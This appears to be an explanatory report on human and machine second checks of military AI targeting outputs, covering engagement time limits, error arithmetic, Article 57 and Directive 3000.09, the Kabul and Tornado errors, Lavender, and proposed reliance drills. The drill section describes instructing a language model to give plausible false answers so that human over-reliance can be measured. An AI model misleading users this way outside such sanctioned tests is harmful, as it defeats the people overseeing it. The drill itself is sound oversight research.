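# Second checks on military AI outputs, their cost in time, and error review after the fact

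## How an AI output leads to the use of force, and how much time there is to check it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in sensor data, rank possible targets and recommend strikes. An AI output is any detection, classification, ranking or recommendation that such a system gives to a person or a weapon. Some outputs are wrong, and militaries have two broad remedies. One is a second check, in which a person or another machine tests the output before its effect is irreversible. A force practises redundant validation when it requires one or more such checks on the same output. The other remedy is delayed error review, in which investigators look for errors once the engagement is over and the force then corrects the system, its data or its procedures.

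A second check takes time, and it has to fit within the engagement window, which is the time between the AI output and the last moment at which acting on it is still useful. The window may be days for a bunker, but it is a fraction of a second for a tank with a rocket-propelled grenade flying towards it.

### From sensor data to weapon release

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. According to Military Times, Maven combines satellite imagery, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one interface, then classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike packages. Somebody could stop an output at several points on its way through such a system.

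The path from an AI output to the use of force starts with a detection. An algorithm marks a shape in an image and gives it a label, such as "vehicle", usually with a confidence score. A second check is simple at this point, since an analyst can look at the same image or another sensor can scan the same place.

Identification takes more work to check, because the picture alone often cannot show whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher or a farm truck, or whether a building inside a military compound has changed hands. The check also has to use separate information about who uses the object now. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* mentions one proposal for doing this, an automated comparison with public sites such as Google Maps that would flag anomalies for a person to examine.

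The next step is nomination, when the object is added to a list of proposed targets. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas) describes a demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, in which Maven moved detections straight into a workflow for military leaders. Staff had previously moved detections by hand across eight or nine systems, which was slow but gave another person a chance to notice a mistake at each hand-over. In US doctrine, the formal check at this stage is target vetting, a review of whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate.

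In the approval step that follows, staff compare the target with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's guidance, and they estimate the harm to civilians. Military lawyers advise and a commander decides. How well this check works depends on what the reviewers have in front of them, even though it looks like the strongest check on the path. According to Military Times, Maven uses Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic, to rank targets by importance and to draft a legal justification for each strike. A reviewer who reads only that draft is checking the system's output against other output from the same system.

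The last check comes at weapon release. A pilot or drone operator may see the target directly, and an operator can steer some weapons away in flight. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times leaves the final strike decision to a human operator. After impact, staff carry out battle damage assessment to determine what the weapon hit and with what effect. By then it is too late for a second check, and the findings can only be used in a delayed error review.

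An error that enters early can go uncaught through all of these steps. If an old database entry places a headquarters where a school now stands, the strike will hit the school even though detection works, the coordinates are right and the weapon lands where intended. Preliminary findings suggest that outdated intelligence of this kind led to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Only a check against current information about the site could catch such an error.

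### Software that advises and weapons that engage

Maven gives a commander a prioritised list, according to Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*, and a person then approves or refuses. Maven does not launch weapons itself. Specialists call such tools decision-support systems.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the governing US text, defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning that a person can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only those targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, but it may still find, track and prioritise candidates and determine when to fire.

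The same second check can protect against error in one system and fail to in another, depending on what happens when nobody completes it in time. With decision-support software, or a semi-autonomous weapon whose operator has not yet chosen a target, nothing fires, and the result of a slow check is a lost target. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon fires unless somebody objects, so a slow check may result in a death.

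The Pentagon is preparing to move from the first arrangement towards the second. Bloomberg News found that the revised targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it, contrasts current systems "in which a human initiates actions" with future ones in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. The document also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The Congressional Research Service (2026) wrote that, as of April 2026, the department was not publicly known to use any frontier AI model (one of the most advanced general-purpose models) in an autonomous weapon.

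Battlefield jamming also limits checks, because a remote operator can check an output only while the radio link holds. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, treats dependence on this link as the main weakness of today's drones and the chief reason for giving them more autonomy.

### Four classes of engagement by time available

**Planned strikes** leave days or hours to check a target. In June 2025 American B-2 bombers flew for about 18 hours from Missouri to hit nuclear sites in Iran, and for most of that flight a commander could still have withdrawn a target. That is enough time for vetting, legal review and a fresh look at the site, but reviewers have to divide their hours among all the targets on the list. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, an average of about one every 86 seconds, according to Washington Post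 figures cited by Military Times.

**Strikes on moving or newly found targets** leave only minutes for a check. On 7 April 2003, a B-1B bomber crew already in the air over Iraq received coordinates for a building in Baghdad where informants had placed Saddam Hussein. The bombs fell about 12 minutes later. He survived, and the strike killed civilians. No AI was involved, but the timing is typical of what US doctrine calls dynamic targeting. In that time, a crew or headquarters can consult one more sensor feed or one lawyer, but has little time to resolve a dispute about the intelligence. Lyngaas reports that General Michael Kurilla, who oversaw the 2025 campaign against Iran, has said his command built a system able to strike over a thousand targets "dynamically" every 24 hours.

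**Air and missile defence** leaves only seconds, or at most about a minute, to check an output. In March 2003 a US Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming anti-radar missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. As a second check, the battery had sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but it received no answer. British investigators found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide.

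**Active protection systems on vehicles** leave only milliseconds for a check. Trophy, an Israeli system for armoured vehicles, detects an incoming rocket or missile by radar and fires a burst of small projectiles at it. It made its first combat interception near Gaza in March 2011. A grenade travelling at an average of 250 metres per second covers 100 metres in 400 milliseconds. A person needs roughly 200 to 250 milliseconds just to react to a light, before thinking about what it means. A machine therefore has to do any second check. The human decision comes earlier, when the crew switches the system on.

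A fast engagement is one with a window of minutes or less. This includes attacks on moving and newly found targets, air and missile defence, and vehicle protection. The term excludes planned strikes, even when a long target list leaves reviewers very little time for each entry, because a commander can postpone them.

### Wrong engagements, missed targets and false rejections

A wrong engagement is the use of force against a person or object that was not a lawful or intended target. The Defense Department's term, "unintended engagement", is slightly broader because it also includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. A missed target is a real target that the system fails to flag. A false rejection occurs when a second check stops a correct AI output.

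Developers often summarize a system's quality by its accuracy, the share of all its outputs that are correct. Accuracy alone does not show how many engagements will be wrong. Suppose a system labels 1,000 objects as "target" or "not a target" and is right 900 times. The table shows three hypothetical cases. In each, a second check stops 80% of the wrong "target" labels and mistakenly stops 20% of the correct ones, and the force strikes every object that passes the check.

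| | Half the objects are targets | Half are targets, cautious system | One in 20 is a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets among 1,000 objects | 500 | 500 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 450 | 400 | 45 |
| Missed targets | 50 | 100 | 5 |
| Wrongly flagged | 50 | 0 | 95 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong engagements without a second check | 50 | 0 | 95 |
| Wrong engagements with a second check | 10 | 0 | 19 |
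| False rejections | 90 | 80 | 9 |

Accuracy is 90% in every case, but the number of wrong engagements without a check ranges from 0 to 95. That number depends on which errors the system makes and how rare real targets are. The cautious system misses more targets but flags no civilian objects. When only one object in 20 is a target, a system that correctly classifies 90% of targets and 90% of civilian objects produces 95 wrong flags and 45 correct ones. A system that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate in that case.

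The value of the second check changes in the same way. Among mostly civilian objects, it prevents 76 wrong engagements but misses nine real targets. When it follows the cautious system, it prevents no wrong engagements and misses 80 real targets. The case for a second check is therefore strongest where there are many civilians and few targets. These figures also rest on the assumption that the check errs independently of the system, which is often too optimistic.

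Maven's published accuracy figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to those data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Tech Brew describes the task as telling a truck from a tree. Maven has changed since then. At 60% accuracy, 1,000 outputs contain 400 errors. Because the figures don't separate misses from wrong flags, anywhere from none to all of those errors could be civilian objects that the system marked as targets. *Testing the Limits*, by Shoker and Dorsey, cites a more recent Pentagon report in which the department claims that a civilian-environment layer for Maven and an AI assistant cut the time for validating information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently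 verified this and that faster validation isn't necessarily more accurate.

A system's confidence score cannot replace a check. Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force said in 2021 that an experimental targeting system had been accurate about 25% of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90%. He blamed the training data.

### A second check is not a test before fielding

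Militaries also test systems before they issue them, and officials sometimes cite those tests when asked about wrong outputs. The tests estimate how often a system fails across many cases. If they show that a detector is wrong four times in ten, its users still need a second check to judge whether a particular output is wrong.

Test results also hold only for conditions like those of the test. Shoker and Dorsey argue for evaluating the model, data, interface, operators and command structure together, at the tempo of real operations. A model that does well on a fixed benchmark may do much worse when people have only seconds to judge each of thousands of outputs. This is a good reason to make tests more realistic, but checks on individual outputs would still be useful, because even a realistic test measures only how often outputs are wrong, not whether a particular one is.

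The U.S. Department of Defense directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to go through realistic trials against adversaries who adapt. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, officials must verify before fielding that a monitoring regime is in place. They must also verify that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour that appears in operation, which is the technical precondition for delayed error review.

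Monitoring is less consistent in practice. The Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. For three of the 10 projects, officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but without monitoring a force has little material for a review.

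### What the law and US policy require

The central legal rule on checking targets is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The United States has signed the Protocol without ratifying it, but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

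What the law requires depends mostly on the word "feasible". States generally read it as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones, so a shorter window lowers what the law demands. Shoker and Dorsey argue that the standard also rises where technology makes an extra precaution possible. On that reading, a commander who leaves an available quick automated check switched off is harder to defend than one who never had it. The duty to cancel continues after approval, but it has practical force only if someone is still watching and able to stop the weapon.

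Article 57 does not mention AI. Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no other explicit limit on where in the process a military may use AI.

US policy is more specific about weapons than about AI outputs. Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". It has no general requirement for a second check on each output. The closest requirement is that a weapon must break off or obtain further operator input if it cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its operators intended.

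The directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided they select only materiel targets (equipment, not people). Patriot-style defences and vehicle protection systems fit this description. The lighter procedure therefore applies to the engagements that leave people the least time for a check. Restricting these weapons to materiel targets provides some of the protection that a check would, but a materiel target can have people inside, as the Tornado did.

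The directive may not cover decision-support software, because it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. CSIS argues that software which selects targets and directs weapons without an operator should itself count as an autonomous weapon. Maven would not meet even that definition, because a person approves each strike. A House bill would require guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

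A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Press coverage in the weeks after the deadline did not clearly report a new text, but one may exist, since the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April and the public learned of it in June. Congress may act separately. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard into law. The bill would also require the military to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and to log system failures and near misses in a single repository.

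## Second checks by people

Neither the law of war nor Directive 3000.09 specifies who should check an AI output or how long the check should take. People can make a second check in several ways. A second analyst can review the intelligence behind the target. Someone in the strike cell, the small team that watches a target and directs the attack, can be assigned to argue against the identification. A rule can also require a minimum wait between the machine's recommendation and the use of the weapon. Any of these can stop a wrong engagement if the person checking sees evidence missed in the first judgement and still has time to act on it.

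### A second analyst

Target vetting is the formal US version of this check. Suppose an AI system marks a building as a militia headquarters. A careful second analyst first reviews the images, intercepts and reports behind the label and checks their dates. The analyst then writes down what the building appears to be, before seeing the system's label or confidence score. Next, the analyst looks for anything that would rule out a headquarters, such as a newer photograph or a listing for a clinic at the same address, and then compares the two answers. If they differ, the target goes back to the staff who proposed it or up to the commander.

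An analyst who begins with the label will tend to look for things that fit it. The analyst needs the reports themselves, because a summary may not show how old they are.

Experts disagree about how separate the two analysts should be. In *Expedient or Reckless*, Elliott argues for a firewall between the intelligence staff who develop targets and the operations staff who choose the munitions, so that the people who carry out strikes do not also decide whom to strike. Cox, a former military lawyer, rejected this in a published reply. He wrote that, in his experience, the two groups work best side by side, and that separating them would lead to missed targets and more harm to civilians.

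Cox also gave some of the most direct testimony for a second reader. He had taken part in thousands of target file reviews, mostly late in the Afghan war, and often found problems that someone without his specialised legal experience would have missed. He wrote that on several occasions, raising these problems prevented a strike that would certainly have caused civilian casualties. This is one man's recollection, and he gave no count of the files he stopped or the correct targets he delayed. He added that lawyers cannot review every file in large-scale combat.

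The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a reviewer can share a room with the first analyst, read all the same reports and still judge separately, as long as nobody asks them to agree first. In Kabul in 2021, a US strike cell had neither good communication nor separate judgement.

### The Kabul strike and the red team

On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The error was human rather than an AI's, but it is relevant because the people involved had hours to check their conclusion and did not correct it.

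Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. US forces had intelligence that attackers would use a Toyota Corolla. A strike cell in Qatar chose a white Corolla and followed it for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker with an American organisation. He stopped at a place that analysts associated with the Islamic State group. The watchers saw a computer bag being handed over, and the airport bomber had used one. They also saw Ahmadi load water cans into the car and mistook the cans for explosives.

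The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he found no violation of law and blamed execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias (reading new information as support for what one already believes). He thought the intelligence was probably correct but had been wrongly linked to this particular house and car. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that the military never tracked the Corolla the intelligence had described.

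The video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed at the time. Said's team found the child afterwards, when they could study the footage without pressure. The staff who operated the surveillance aircraft might have added their own doubts, but they could reach the strike cell only through a secure chat.

Said recommended a procedure against confirmation bias, better sharing of information within the cell and with its supporting teams, and a better assessment of whether civilians are present. The procedure would use a "red team", a person in the cell whose job is to question its conclusions. Said told reporters, in remarks that Army Times published, that this person would point out that an action which could be "nefarious" could also be "very benign".

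The red-team member would hear each inference as the cell made it and offer an innocent explanation, such as that aid workers carry computers or that people in Kabul carry water. The member would then ask what observation could distinguish the two explanations and have someone look for it. Unlike a second analyst, the red team does not have to make its own identification. It only has to make sure the cell continues to consider the innocent explanation until the evidence rules it out.

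A red team might not have saved the family. Said's view was only that one might help avoid such errors. A defence official who described the review to reporters said that better communication might have raised more doubts without preventing the strike. A red team in Qatar would have watched the same video as everyone else, and the United States had no ground intelligence in Kabul that could have settled who Ahmadi was. The team's best chance of preventing the strike was to spot the child, because a person with no stake in confirming the identification could have spent the last minutes searching the compound for civilians.

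Objections can also do harm by causing delay. If the car had carried a bomb, a long argument could have let it reach an airport full of evacuees. The role also works badly if the same person objects every time, because commanders learn to discount the objections. Said limited his recommendations to time-limited defensive strikes in cities, arguing that typical counterterrorism strikes draw on days of intelligence. The red team is therefore meant for hurried cases. His own example lasted eight hours, but a cell with three minutes could hear one challenge and perhaps check one fact.

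If an AI system had picked out the Corolla, a red team would have had a harder job. An analyst can explain why a computer bag seemed important, but a confidence score usually comes without reasons, so the red team has less reasoning to challenge and must go back to the images and reports.

### The five-second proposal

A minimum delay needs no extra staff, and a legislature can set its length in law. In 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human to decide before any autonomous lethal engagement.

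The delay would start when the system recommends an engagement and last at least five seconds. During that time, the operator would take in the recommendation, assess the target and its surroundings, and intervene if the machine was wrong. The weapon could fire only after the delay. ARI wants human authorisation to become the legal default, so that anyone who wishes to remove the person from the decision must justify it. Operational commanders could waive the delay where the mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. They could also require a longer delay, for instance where many civilians live nearby or the type of target is ambiguous.

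ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* sets out the exclusions, which cover weapons that engage incoming munitions, such as Trophy, the similar Iron Fist system, and guns or missiles that shoot down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. The projectile's flight time determines the time available to respond, which no statute can lengthen.

Under an exclusion of this kind, the delay no longer applies once the system itself classifies an object as an incoming missile. In the 2003 Tornado shooting that classification was the error, so a rule that exempted missile interceptions would probably not have protected the two airmen. The same problem would arise with any weapon that can engage both munitions and crewed vehicles.

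The floor would make little difference to planned strikes, which already allow hours. It matters for attacks on people, vehicles and ships in which a machine might otherwise fire almost at once. ARI concedes that the floor would put US forces at a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded systems that engage at machine speed, but argues that slow data links already delay US systems, and that Aegis, the Navy's ship-based air defence system, and Patriot leave their supervisors some seconds to intervene. The data-link argument is weak because a mandatory pause would add to any existing delay. The waiver is a better answer, though the floor would no longer be the default if commanders waived it routinely.

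Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee on 19 May 2026 that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He cited the threat from adversaries, lessons from Iran, and planned weapons such as a space-based interceptor that would have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of its launch. He wanted policy to distinguish levels of risk, which is compatible with a minimum review time for some weapons but does not imply one.

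### From drivers to targeting

The five-second figure comes largely from research on drivers of automated cars, who sometimes have to take back control at short notice. ARI treats this as the closest civilian parallel to an operator facing a machine's recommendation. On its reading, people with less than about three seconds cannot form even a minimal picture of the situation. Five seconds is midway between that minimum and the roughly seven seconds after which extra time improves their understanding less.

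ARI cites an experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness*. In it, 34 people watched animated clips of a three-lane road from the driver's viewpoint, but did not drive or take back control of a car. Each person watched 24 clips, which lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was slower or faster than their own.

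Participants did better with more time, but how long they kept improving depended on the question. Their counts of the cars stopped improving significantly at about seven seconds, and their placement of the cars at about 12. Their judgements of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds. ARI's seven-second point therefore describes how long people need to count the objects in front of them. They need far longer to work out how those objects are moving, which lets them predict what happens next. The five-second figure is an interpolation, because none of the clips lasted five seconds.

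Experiments in which people did resume driving had mixed results. Lu and colleagues summarise one in which few drivers with two seconds' warning got through a hazard safely, while those with five or eight seconds did considerably better. This result supports ARI. In another, participants needed at least eight seconds to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as they did when already in control. In a further simulator experiment, 50 participants played a tablet game until the warning came. Those given four seconds looked towards 29% of hidden hazards, and those given six seconds looked towards 47%. At around five seconds, most people therefore missed most of the hazards that were not already obvious.

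Lu and colleagues do not recommend a single warning time, because the time people need depends strongly on how complicated the scene is. They also think their results may understate that time, because their participants were young, came from an engineering university and had nothing to do but watch.

The lower bound carries over fairly well to targeting, since someone who cannot count the cars on a simple road in two seconds will not verify a target in two seconds. The rest of the inference is much weaker because a driver and an operator need different information. A driver needs to know where the other cars are and where they are going, and the windscreen and mirrors show nearly all of it. An operator needs to know what an object is, who is using it and whether the law permits an attack. The picture alone often cannot show this, and in those cases looking at it for longer will not help.

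The upper bound of ten seconds has a different problem, which is that ARI bases it on research about delayed data. In that research, delays of about ten seconds in position updates made combat identification significantly worse. The source appears to be a Canadian defence report, Bryant and Smith (2011), *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*. Blue-force tracking shows operators where friendly units last reported themselves to be, so if reports arrive ten seconds late, the positions shown are out of date. An operator who has a live feed and waits ten seconds before firing still sees current information, which may improve during the wait. The finding is a good reason to keep the data fresh, but it does not set a limit on how long a person may usefully deliberate.

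In ARI's own example, a naval officer sees a recommendation to engage a fast attack boat, with a 94% confidence score. She has time to read the score, but not to ask whether the radio emitter that the system matched to the boat is really aboard it, or whether the training data included this type of hull seen from this angle. With a floor of five guaranteed seconds, she still could not answer either question, because both require her to open another source or speak to another person.

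Five seconds is enough time to veto a label that is plainly wrong, such as "launcher" on a picture of a bus, but not to check the evidence behind the label. ARI accepts part of this, calling time necessary but not sufficient without training, a good interface and a command culture that expects scrutiny. It also holds that a Patriot operator in 2003 had less than ten seconds and could not exercise real control, although British investigators put that crew's time at about a minute. If ten seconds was too short for a trained operator, a five-second minimum is hard to defend as more than a first step, which is how ARI presents it.

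### Twenty seconds for each name

Witnesses told a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The best-known example of this concern is Lavender, an Israeli military tool that combines data about people in Gaza and suggests which of them belong to Hamas or other armed groups.

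In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported on Lavender, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence sources. They said that in the first weeks of the war the tool had marked about 37,000 Palestinian men as potential targets. According to the sources, an analyst spent about 20 seconds on each man before approving the recommendation, and they described their own role as a "rubber stamp". The magazine gave Lavender's error rate as about 10%. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 men were on it by mistake.

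Twenty seconds is four times ARI's floor. In that time a reviewer can read a short profile and perhaps notice an obvious mismatch, but cannot recheck the phone records and informants' reports from which the tool inferred that a man was a militant. The errors would lie in that inference. At the tool's error rate, a reviewer who approved every name would be right nine times out of ten and would rarely learn of the mistakes, so they could work for weeks without seeing a reason to doubt their own competence.

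The Israeli military rejects this account. It says that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that the people in it are not confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. It also denies outright any policy to kill tens of thousands of people. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, add that the military uses the tools only at a preliminary stage, after which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine the recommendations and sometimes send them back. Elliott notes that the military did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure.

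The two accounts could both be true. Elliott suggests that the Israeli side describes how the process was designed, while the sources describe how people used it under pressure, when the air force was striking about 36 targets an hour. Cox thinks Elliott trusts the press reports too readily, since unnamed sources may be biased or may know only part of the process. Whether a fuller review followed the 20 seconds would decide the matter, but public evidence does not show whether one did. If there was a fuller review, the hurried approval was a first sorting of names and did limited damage. Otherwise, it was the only human check and could not have tested what it was supposed to test.

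### How strongly people defer to a machine

Hurried approval is often attributed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing other evidence. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) surveys the research on this bias and concludes that experiments have consistently found excessive trust in automated systems, especially in complex tasks and under time pressure. The earliest work it cites is an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999.

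There is much less evidence on how large the effect is among soldiers and analysts who use current systems. ARI writes that the bias grows as engagement times shrink, citing a 2004 conference paper by Cummings on time-critical decision aids and a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues in a medical informatics journal. Both are older than the software now in use, and ARI gives no sample size or effect size from either. Its argument makes it likely that hurried operators defer too much, but ARI does not estimate how many wrong outputs they let through.

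An analyst may approve a name in 20 seconds because of misplaced trust in the tool, or because a superior wants the list finished by evening, so fast approval alone does not prove automation bias. In Kabul, the watchers kept to a wrong identification that they had made themselves. These causes need different remedies. Training in scepticism may reduce misplaced trust in a tool, but it will do little about time pressure.

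In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, participants' ratings of whether they had enough time were not significantly related to how accurately they reproduced the scene. Asking operators whether they had enough time may therefore reveal little about the quality of their checks, even if they answer sincerely.

### Reliance drills

A more direct method is to plant errors and count how many of them people catch. Hunter and colleagues call this a reliance drill and compare it with the fake scam emails that companies send to their own employees. They define over-reliance narrowly, as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. By this definition, accepting a wrong answer to a question that nobody could have answered is not over-reliance.

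The drill has five steps.

1. The investigators decide how to impair the AI. The mistakes must be hard enough to go unnoticed by someone who isn't checking, yet within reach of someone who is.
2. They assess the risk that a planted mistake could do real harm.
3. They run the drill, either by editing outputs by hand or by instructing the system to mislead. In one demonstration, an instruction of this kind led a language model to give a false medical answer with a plausible explanation, to a question that it normally got right.
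4. They look for harm that the drill itself has caused, such as anxiety among staff or a new reluctance to believe correct outputs.
5. They correct over-reliance, starting with a simple warning and moving on to training or changes in procedure if the problem persists.

Hunter and colleagues describe a hypothetical military drill in which command-and-control operators who receive AI warnings of hostile activity look for errors planted in the AI's output. The drill must take place in a dedicated training environment, since a planted error in a live operation could kill someone. Sessions would be long enough for operators to get as tired and bored as they would on duty. The errors would range from slight overstatements of a harmless signal to potentially lethal misreadings, and operators would have to find them by comparing the AI's conclusions with other data. If many operators missed the same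 kind of error, the military might introduce a checklist.

All of this remains a proposal. To test it, Hunter and colleagues suggest a randomised trial in which about 150 or more medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions in an hour. One group would work alone, one would have AI assistance, and one would have the same assistance with one or two planted errors, then be told whether they caught them. Comparing the groups would show whether the drill reduces over-reliance and whether it makes people so suspicious that their overall results get worse. Even a good result among medical students would not show how targeting staff would behave.

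A drill for targeting should therefore mix planted errors with correct outputs and record both the share of errors that operators stop and the share of correct outputs that they stop by mistake. The earlier example of 1,000 objects assumed 80% for the first rate and 20% for the second. Drills could replace such assumptions with measurements, but only with enough trials. If an operator catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. Planting errors more often would narrow the interval but also distort the result, because people who meet a mistake in every fifth output will check more carefully than people who expect one in a hundred.

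The same method could test the five-second floor directly, instead of inferring it from driving. Investigators would give operators the same planted errors with 5, 20, 60 or 300 seconds to respond, and see at which time limit the catch rate rises. The answer would probably differ by type of error. Operators might catch a bus labelled as a launcher in a few seconds, but they would miss an outdated record in a target file however long they had, unless they could open a current source.

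## Second checks by machines, and when they repeat the first error

A person with five or twenty seconds rarely has time to open another source. Software can often query one in that time, compare the answer with the AI output and hold the output if the two conflict, even for every entry on a list of a thousand. But a machine check may be wrong about the same objects as the system it checks, for example because both learned from the same photographs or read the same old database. The check then approves an error it was meant to stop. An error that both systems make because they rely on the same data, training or assumption is called a common-cause error. A check's usefulness depends largely on how many of the first system's errors are of this kind.

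Machine checks differ mainly in what they examine. A second model evaluates the same evidence as the first. A cross-check compares the output with data from another source, such as a different sensor or a list of protected sites. A run-time monitor checks only the output and blocks it if it falls outside fixed limits.

### Second models

Suppose a detector marks an object in a drone image as a rocket launcher. A second model receives the same image, without the first label, and produces its own label. If the labels match, the software passes the output on; if they differ, it stops the output or sends it to a person. This design needs no new sensor or data, and it can catch errors specific to one model. It fails when something in the image misleads both models, such as a farm truck carrying pipes, seen from an angle absent from both models' training data.

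Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) show in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* how shared errors distort such a check. They used one language model's answers as the key for marking other models. This method overrated models less accurate than the marking model, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the marking model had made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company. The method underrated more accurate models, because their right answers counted as wrong on questions the marking model had got wrong. A second model in a targeting system would probably do both, approving errors it shares with the first system and stopping correct outputs where the first system is more accurate.

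For some outputs, nobody can establish afterwards whether the check was right. *From Reliability to Fit*, from the US Army War College, points out that operators can in principle verify a machine's identification of an enemy vehicle and retrain the model if it was wrong. It says that language models that analyse intelligence or plan operations pose a different challenge. Unlike the identity of a vehicle, the relative importance of two targets is a matter of judgement, so agreement between two language models on a ranking does not show that the ranking is right.

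A second check can also repeat the first error when the system being checked gathers its own evidence. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, observe that agents choose which sources to query and so build their own picture of the situation. A second model that reads only the file an agent has put together cannot notice a report the agent left out, so it needs its own access to the sources.

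### Cross-checks against separate data

A cross-check uses the location, time and label of an AI output to search for the same object in a source that the first system did not use. It can return a match, a conflict or no answer.

A second-sensor check tests whether a radar or a heat camera also detects something at that spot that fits the label. A launcher that has just driven into position should have a warm engine, so a cold object would be a reason to stop. The check fails if the other sensor is pointing elsewhere or if the object moves between the two readings. It also fails if the possible objects share the property being measured, as when a launcher and a farm truck both have warm engines.

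A no-strike list is a register of sites that forces must not attack, such as hospitals, schools and places of worship. The software measures the distance from the proposed aim point to each listed site and blocks or flags the output if one is too close. Because it compares positions rather than appearances, it can catch a clinic that looks exactly like a barracks from the air, provided the clinic is on the list. It also fails if staff filled the target database and the no-strike list from the same old survey, because both records will then describe the clinic as a barracks. An outdated record of this kind will pass any check that relies on it. Global Security Review also considers such a record a likely cause of the Minab strike.

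Military staff did not compile public maps, so these maps are less likely to repeat an error in a target file. But their quality varies and may be poorest in war zones, and almost anyone, including the enemy, can edit some of them. A conflict between a target file and a public map is therefore a better reason to call in a person, as the proposed comparison with Google Maps would, than to veto a strike automatically.

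Designers also have to decide what the software should do when the other source returns no answer. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 got no reply to its electronic query. A missing reply could mean an enemy missile or a friendly jet with faulty equipment. The query used a different signal from the radar classification, so the two were independent in principle, but the query protected only aircraft that could reply. According to Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), the inquiry found faults in identification logic, procedures and equipment.

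### Run-time monitors

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, describes a common approach in which a watchdog compares an AI system's output with operational limits that engineers set in advance, and takes control if the output falls outside them. In a weapon, a watchdog might block any engagement outside a marked area, after a set time, or against an object whose speed does not match its label. It reads a few numbers from the output and returns "pass" or "block".

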